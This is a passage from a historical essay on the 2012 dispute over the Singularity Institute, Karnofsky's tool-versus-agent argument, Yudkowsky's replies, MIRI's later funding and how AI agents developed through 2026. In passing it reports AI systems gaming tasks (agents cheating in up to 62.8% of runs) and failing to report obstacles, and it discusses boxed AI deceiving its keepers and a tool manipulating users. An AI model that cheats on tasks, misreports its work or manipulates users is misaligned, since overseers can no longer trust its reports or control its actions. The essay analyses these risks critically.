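Amodei said in his comments on the GiveWell post that most of the extreme threats people talked about were poorly understood and far off. To him, the question was whether anybody could do anything about them yet, and he saw little use in detailed calculations until people understood the threats well enough to act.

### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

In May 2012 Karnofsky published the evaluation of the institute that GiveWell's readers had been asking for. GiveWell as a whole endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but the arguments were his own. In the February interview he had given little weight to his opinions about AI. Since then he had talked at length with the institute's supporters and with other people who knew the subject, and had read most of what Yudkowsky had written on LessWrong. He now thought that his objections were more than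 a layman's misunderstandings, and that the institute had published no clear answer to them.

In his first objection, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI and written a formal argument that the AGI's goals were Friendly. He also supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the AGI on, he estimated a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AGI.

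Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky added that the programmers might implement their values correctly, only to find that those values were catastrophic. Or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody would notice until the machine had already made large changes. He believed that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", meaning ways to test a plan against results and correct it.

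His third objection was that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would probably turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He put the chance of this at over 90%. One reason was his argument to Tallinn that narrow AI would change the world first and make earlier theories moot. He also doubted that programmers could separate intelligence from Friendliness in practice. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought a successful AGI project might end up with something like Friendliness without aiming for it.

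If these two estimates are independent, there is less than a 1% chance both that the theory matters and that a machine built on it turns out well. But a donor who takes expected values literally would pay for a 1% chance of preventing extinction. So Karnofsky still needed something like his August argument, and he referred readers to it.

Karnofsky mentioned other doubts, such as whether even a hostile AGI would attack people when it could negotiate. He wrote that humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it and might prefer an honest deal if mosquitoes could make one. He said he would have found the institute's case strong if his only doubts had been like this one.

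### Tools and agents

The second objection was more serious for the institute, because if Karnofsky was right, the institute was making a catastrophe more likely. He revised the Google Maps AGI idea from his emails to Tallinn, now using the terms "tool" and "agent", which people have used since. A tool uses the data it already has to calculate which action would best achieve some aim, then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that whenever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose which of the two to build.

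Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the Oracle AI in the institute's writings. He took those writings to describe an agent locked in a box, with its own goals and perhaps a motive to trick its keepers. A tool in his sense has no goals, so he thought it a "category error" to describe it as wanting anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the options badly, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

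In the post, Karnofsky also answered some objections more fully than he had in the emails. He argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend how to collect them and leave the decision to people, who could hand over more of this work as they came to trust it. Programmers who want a tool to improve itself can stop the process after a fixed number of rounds and keep the resulting tool. Someone who launches an agent anyway in a race for power is already ignoring ordinary caution and is unlikely to stop and apply a theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky thought the remedy for that danger was security against reckless people.

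Karnofsky complained that the institute had simply assumed that an AGI would be an agent. When he asked for arguments, people referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, but it defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which was the premise he was disputing. He thought a tool AGI could help people experiment their way towards a safe agent, while the institute encouraged them to get the theory right without experiments.

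### Complaints about the organisation

Karnofsky warned that the next part of his case might seem personal. GiveWell could normally judge a charity by whether its programme had worked before. Nobody had ever done what the institute was trying to do, so he had to judge its people instead.

Karnofsky thought that an organisation whose main aims included raising awareness should have produced clear answers to his objections by then. The institute also still lacked impressive endorsements. People cited Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but their talks at the Singularity Summit gave him the impression that both disagreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel, for example, seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected AGI to be catastrophic by default.

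Karnofsky repeated his February demand for recognisable achievements, now describing them as a feedback loop the institute had avoided. The institute had recently published a strategic plan and monthly updates, but he found few goals in them that anyone could hold it to, beyond things like a new website and "publish more papers".

Karnofsky was also bothered that staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Their usual evidence was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays and agreed with nearly all of them, but he compared them to good essays on what makes a basketball player great, which don't show that the writer can play. He suspected that this overconfidence led the institute to blame its critics' reasoning when it failed to persuade them, and to hire people who already agreed with it.

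Most of the institute's time seemed to go to LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books instead of AI or Friendliness theory. Finally, Karnofsky cited a theft that Reinhart had found in the tax filings. The $118,803 stolen was about 22% of a year's budget of $541,080. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls and had seen no satisfactory public explanation. He dated it to 2009, while Muehlhauser dated it to 2010.

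Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money from the institute. He thought this would do more for its mission than donating, if only because of the incentive it would create, though he didn't want to cut off its funding entirely. Donors who cared about existential risk could instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which they recommend grants later. They could put "existential risk" in the fund's name so that new groups would know money was available.

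He also set out what might change his mind. He promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of replies if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board authorised them for publication. This requirement meant that he did not have to answer hundreds of commenters, and that the institute had to decide which arguments it was willing to defend. Impressive achievements or endorsements might also move him, and clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil in support of Friendliness theory would move him "somewhat".

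### Muehlhauser's concessions

Muehlhauser had seen a draft, and Karnofsky printed his reaction at the top. He thought the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a comment under the post he listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him and Louie Helm:

- It had a working donor database, a strategic plan and monthly progress reports.
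- Staff kept work logs, and Muehlhauser monitored every project.
- It had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. It had also won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money.
- It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined.
- It had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up its main technical result, a theory of decision-making, for a leading journal.

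He concluded only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". When somebody replied that none of this could have happened without more funding, he disagreed, saying that most of the changes had cost very little and that he had found many of them in a beginner's handbook for nonprofits. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He also wrote that when he started as an intern in April 2011, he and others on the staff had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

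This strongly supports Karnofsky's organisational criticisms, since it comes from the institute's own director and describes the months when Karnofsky was interviewing its staff and its donor. One commenter who had watched other charities grow thought the institute was quite normal, because small groups often take years to make changes that look obvious afterwards. That may excuse the institute, but donors in 2011 would still have been funding it through those years.

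### Yudkowsky on tool AI

Yudkowsky answered the second objection in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He began by rejecting Tallinn's concession that the institute's work would not apply to a Google Maps AGI. He argued that a tool and an agent would be much the same internally. Both need a model of the world, and for both, somebody has to work out how the program will find the user within that model and what the user wants. Leaving out self-modification removes only one part of the work, so he would look for almost the same team to build either.

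He then went through Karnofsky's pseudocode. Since no planner can check every possible action, the program's answer will depend partly on which plans its search method finds. The program also couldn't simply run the human method of prediction on faster hardware. It took researchers about thirty years to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube and to write a program that finds such solutions. To do better than people at problems like this, a machine has to do original research and write its own code.

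The line of pseudocode that reports the result also poses problems. If a chess program recommends a move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers could score plans partly on how well the user understands them, but the program would then select wording for its effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

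He also denied that the institute had neglected an obvious idea. Famous AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't proposed it, and other people had each told the institute that some different solution was obvious. He added that most software acts without making suggestions first, though people notice the programs that do make them and forget about the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval.

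He concluded from this that the world needs full-time specialists who can judge which designs are safe and whether to build a tool. In response to Karnofsky's 90% figure, he asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something fatal, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

His analysis of the pseudocode is the best part of the reply. It shows that "only displays the result" leaves out several unsolved problems, and that some solutions would bring back the manipulation Karnofsky wanted to avoid. The conclusion about specialists is a weaker reason to donate. The world may need them, but that doesn't show that the institute had them or could train them.

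Karnofsky responded in the comments with a test case based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky had praised the definition for being precise enough to show that such an agent would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry that policy out by other means.

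Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own sensory data, and that nobody knew how to make it aim at anything in the outside world. Its plans would be raw motor commands that a person could not read. Even listing a plan's "effects" requires knowing what people care about. A plan to rescue a grandmother from a burning house might also destroy her music collection, and the program would have to identify that loss as worth mentioning.

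Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI for its precision and wasn't recommending it. He pointed out that Google Maps also works from limited data by methods its users can't follow, and still uses a map to explain its results to them. He asked why developers would stop building such interfaces and testing as they went. Yudkowsky objected to arguing from analogies with ordinary software. The program that won Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers could, and asked for real examples of his approach failing. A reader offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code, where programmers try to prove safety before they run the whole system, and neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky changed his position.

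### How high to set the bar

In July Muehlhauser answered the rest of Karnofsky's post. He agreed that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and said the institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had emphasised LessWrong and the Summit to build a movement that would attract the money and exceptional mathematicians a Friendly AI team would need. The authorised replies, which also included his May comment and Yudkowsky's essay, totalled 13,940 words, just over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read.

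Muehlhauser mainly argued that Karnofsky had understood the institute's mission too narrowly. The mission didn't depend on a hard takeoff or on one design for a Friendly agent. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they wouldn't necessarily do what people want, and that starting research right away could improve the odds of a good outcome. He also thought the first objection reduced to the second. The institute had always said Friendly AI was very hard, and he thought this was a reason not to work on it only if tools were a safer alternative. He doubted that tools would be enough, because even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

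Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker against a broader mission, but he thought a broader mission also raised the standard for the organisation. Donors can check whether a group has done a narrow task, but if it proposes to do whatever reduces the risk from AI, donors have little to judge it by except the quality of its people. He still wasn't impressed enough with the institute's people. He also denied that his first objection depended on tools, because there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet.

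Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser thought that if existential risk matters most, a donor should ask which group reduces it best. Karnofsky compared the institute with every organisation that asks for donations, and didn't accept that existential risk should dominate all other concerns. He attributed the disagreement to their different views of Pascal's Mugging.

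Muehlhauser had warned that the charity running a donor-advised fund may legally ignore the donor's wishes, but after looking into it he agreed that the large providers Karnofsky named probably wouldn't. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard for the broad mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. Muehlhauser also wanted an answer. Karnofsky's advice to donors depended on it, because money held in a fund can't help reduce AI risk until there is an organisation worth giving it to.

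## How the funder's views and the 2011 predictions fared, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), left most of its community-building and rationality training to other groups, and focused on mathematical research. Karnofsky kept arguing with its leaders, and MIRI published four of their conversations from 2013 and early 2014.

Amodei joined one of them in October 2013, along with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling Friendliness on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing results to somebody else's AGI project decades later. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could contain a neural-network vision system built by Google whose inner workings nobody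 understood. Yudkowsky accepted that, as long as the component only interpreted data. But he didn't think anyone could add Friendliness to a finished system or rely on testing it. He argued that ten thousand successful trials in simulation prove little about the first trial in the real world, because the circumstances have changed. Steinhardt thought developers could add safety later if they did more technical work first, which is closer to what AI companies now try to do.

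In January 2014 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, they first found that they meant different things by "existential risk". Karnofsky took it to mean sudden extinction, while the other two included any future that fell drastically short of humanity's potential. He still preferred doing obvious good to planning for the far future, because "the track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad". But when Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on dangers such as AI, Karnofsky said less than Good Ventures had. Good Ventures was the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and worked closely with GiveWell.

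### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his reversal in the 2016 document for Open Philanthropy where he also recalled his early interest in the institute. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has a community of qualified experts. Since no such experts endorsed the institute, he concluded that they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to state. His best guess was that these arguments resembled his own distinction between tools and agents.

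He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. By June 2014 he was trying to find out whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from neglect, and he guessed neglect.

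The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message much like MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read didn't convince him, and none of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools. In early 2015, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist, though he didn't take the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom. No academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had thought about the issues more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

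Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning also changed his mind. In deep learning, a program learns from data by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, which people can't easily interpret. In reinforcement learning, it learns to act by trial, error and reward. Karnofsky had known that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be hard to see how an algorithm reaches its answer, but he had thought both unlikely. He now saw a greater risk that tools would prove infeasible, though he didn't give up on them altogether.

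His faith in feedback loops weakened for other reasons. When GiveWell looked into the history of philanthropy, he found more large successes without such loops than he had expected. Bell Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA seemed to have produced great value with little competition or accountability. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it was logical and had no obvious flaw.

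Karnofsky said that next time he would be slower to treat a lack of endorsements as evidence against an argument, and would spend more time investigating ideas that sounded important but strange. He would also need less evidence before concluding that experts had ignored an idea rather than refuted it. But he did not think he could easily have changed his mind sooner. He had talked at length with the institute's defenders, understood their basic logic and considered whether he was just avoiding low-status people. He thought new observations had changed his mind, rather than the discovery of a fallacy.

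This is convincing about Bostrom's book and the rise of deep learning, which Karnofsky could not have observed in 2011. It is less convincing about the missing counterarguments, because he could have asked a number of AI researchers for them before treating their silence as one of his main reasons.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, after examining the organisation much more thoroughly than GiveWell had in 2011. MIRI chose five recent papers or results for review, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four technical advisors, including Amodei and Steinhardt, reviewed the four that had been written up, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to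 understand the research.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on computer-checked proof by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

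MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If so, their verdict was not evidence of whether MIRI had made progress. But at least one reviewer was impressed, so good work could impress a reviewer, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the work than the methods it was already using.

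It considered anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000. The staff weren't sure their assessment was right, particularly because Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They wanted more researchers in the field and a variety of approaches. They also wanted to reward MIRI for explaining the problem of AI's values early and for the time its staff had spent on the review. But they thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

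| Date | Amount | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | The review of five results, and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review of a later paper |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining for people moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

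These grants add up to about $14.8 million. The paper behind the 2017 increase, which an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised, was on "logical induction", a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Karnofsky had rejected arguments based on infinitesimal chances in 2011. This chance was larger, but the reasoning was much closer to that of MIRI's supporters than to GiveWell's old standard of proof.

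In 2019 and 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amounts. The 2020 grant included about $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money together came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of the predicted budget. Annual support had therefore grown almost ninefold since 2016, though the published assessment of the research had improved only a little.

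That December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions its leaders had been most excited about since 2017. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of that work private, so outsiders had few papers from which to predict the failure.

Tallinn now makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of recommenders studies the applications, and each estimates how valuable the first dollar to an applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. A computer program combines these estimates into proposed grants, favouring applicants whom at least one recommender strongly supports over those whom everybody mildly likes. Tallinn and the other funders decide how much weight each recommender gets and can change the result.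 This method lets a funder back unusual work without general agreement that it is good, but it still relies on the recommenders' opinions.

In 2025 the fund offered MIRI $1.6 million on condition that other donors matched it. Those donors gave $1.8 million, and early in 2026 Moskovitz gave another $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). By then, MIRI was raising money mainly to warn the public and governments about AI.

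### Would people let AI act?

All three men on the May 2011 call now have ties to Anthropic. Amodei is its chief executive and a co-founder. Karnofsky joined its technical staff in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and has a financial interest in the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its president. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and his stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*).

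Karnofsky had told Tallinn that people let software act only once they are very confident that doing so is safe. For more than a decade, he seemed right about AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, answered questions and left any action to the user. Early coding assistants suggested lines that a programmer could accept or reject.

Companies now sell agents that run commands, edit files and use websites, without waiting until they are very confident in them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. OpenAI released them anyway, with extra instructions in its coding agent that substantially reduce the problem. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan found that agents cheated on their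 tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

Karnofsky was right that tools would come first, but wrong about what people would demand before moving on to agents. He was imagining a machine whose first mistake might be catastrophic. Most mistakes by a coding agent are easy to undo, so users accept a failure rate they wouldn't accept from an aircraft.

### The master program

Tallinn had warned that anyone could turn a predictor into an agent with a trivial program that kept asking it for the next action. Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of a text. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published AutoGPT, which was very similar to the program Tallinn had described. It repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal and then carried out that step.

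AutoGPT often got stuck. Agents became good at long tasks largely because developers used reinforcement learning to train models to act, which fits the reason Karnofsky gave in 2016 for changing his mind. Tallinn had assumed a superhuman predictor, so AutoGPT's failures don't refute him, but they show that running a model in a loop was easier than getting it to act well.

Competition has pushed in the same direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. He wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Muehlhauser had raised the same problem of rival teams in 2012.

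Some researchers still want to build something like Karnofsky's tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect uncertainty about the theories. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that LawZero's donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for building powerful tools instead of autonomous general AI.

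These proposals revive Karnofsky's design but not his prediction. He expected developers to prefer tools without any urging, while Bengio and Aguirre are trying to change an industry that prefers agents. One of Bengio's intended uses for Scientist AI is to estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high, which assumes that other people will keep building agents.

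### AI as a programmer

Tallinn's prediction that developers would use early AI systems as programmers has come true. Infobae reported in October 2026, from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

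Karnofsky had expected people to ask for improvements and review them, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code themselves. But with 45 times as much code per engineer, nobody can read it all as carefully as before, so recognising an unsafe improvement has become a practical problem.

The same work is relevant to their argument about a hard takeoff. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Tallinn expected this kind of self-reinforcing progress, but so far it is much slower than a hard takeoff, and people have had time to measure it.

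### Did the early theory become moot?

Karnofsky's favourite prediction was that people working with better AI would make the institute's research moot. MIRI's leaders have indeed stopped relying on most of that research. MIRI (2025) wrote that technical work was its main focus until about 2022 and that only a small amount continues. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that the field was very unlikely to solve the problem in time to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would concentrate on policy and communications. It hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

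MIRI changed course because AI was advancing faster than the theory, whereas Karnofsky had expected advances in AI to help complete the theory or replace it. The 2016 reviewers came closer to what happened when they said the research would be of little use if deep learning produced advanced AI first. Some people at MIRI still defend the research. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called the theory team's work "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

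The more efficient tools that Karnofsky expected now exist, at least for mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Such a team could probably redo much of the formal work in Fallenstein and Kumar's paper quickly. But it couldn't have replaced MIRI's early warning, since MIRI was already writing about the problem in depth in 2001. Tallinn had valued that warning most, and Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI money partly for it.

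Karnofsky was also wrong to expect powerful narrow AI to come first. Narrow systems mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, but the models that now write code and prove theorems are general-purpose. People therefore have less time than he expected to use AI for work on Friendliness before they build AI that needs to be Friendly.

### AGI by 2031

Tallinn's estimate of at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades runs until 2031. Karnofsky found it reasonable, so it doesn't favour either of them. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of those two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so they aren't yet AGI as the term was used in 2011. But in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In late 2023, half of the MIRI researchers who answered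 a poll already expected AGI within about nine years. Tallinn's 10% now looks low, though he offered it only as a minimum.

On 5 December 2026 Tallinn called for a moratorium on training new AI models because they could begin to improve themselves without human involvement. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported that he would let people keep using existing models while preparing for the next steps.
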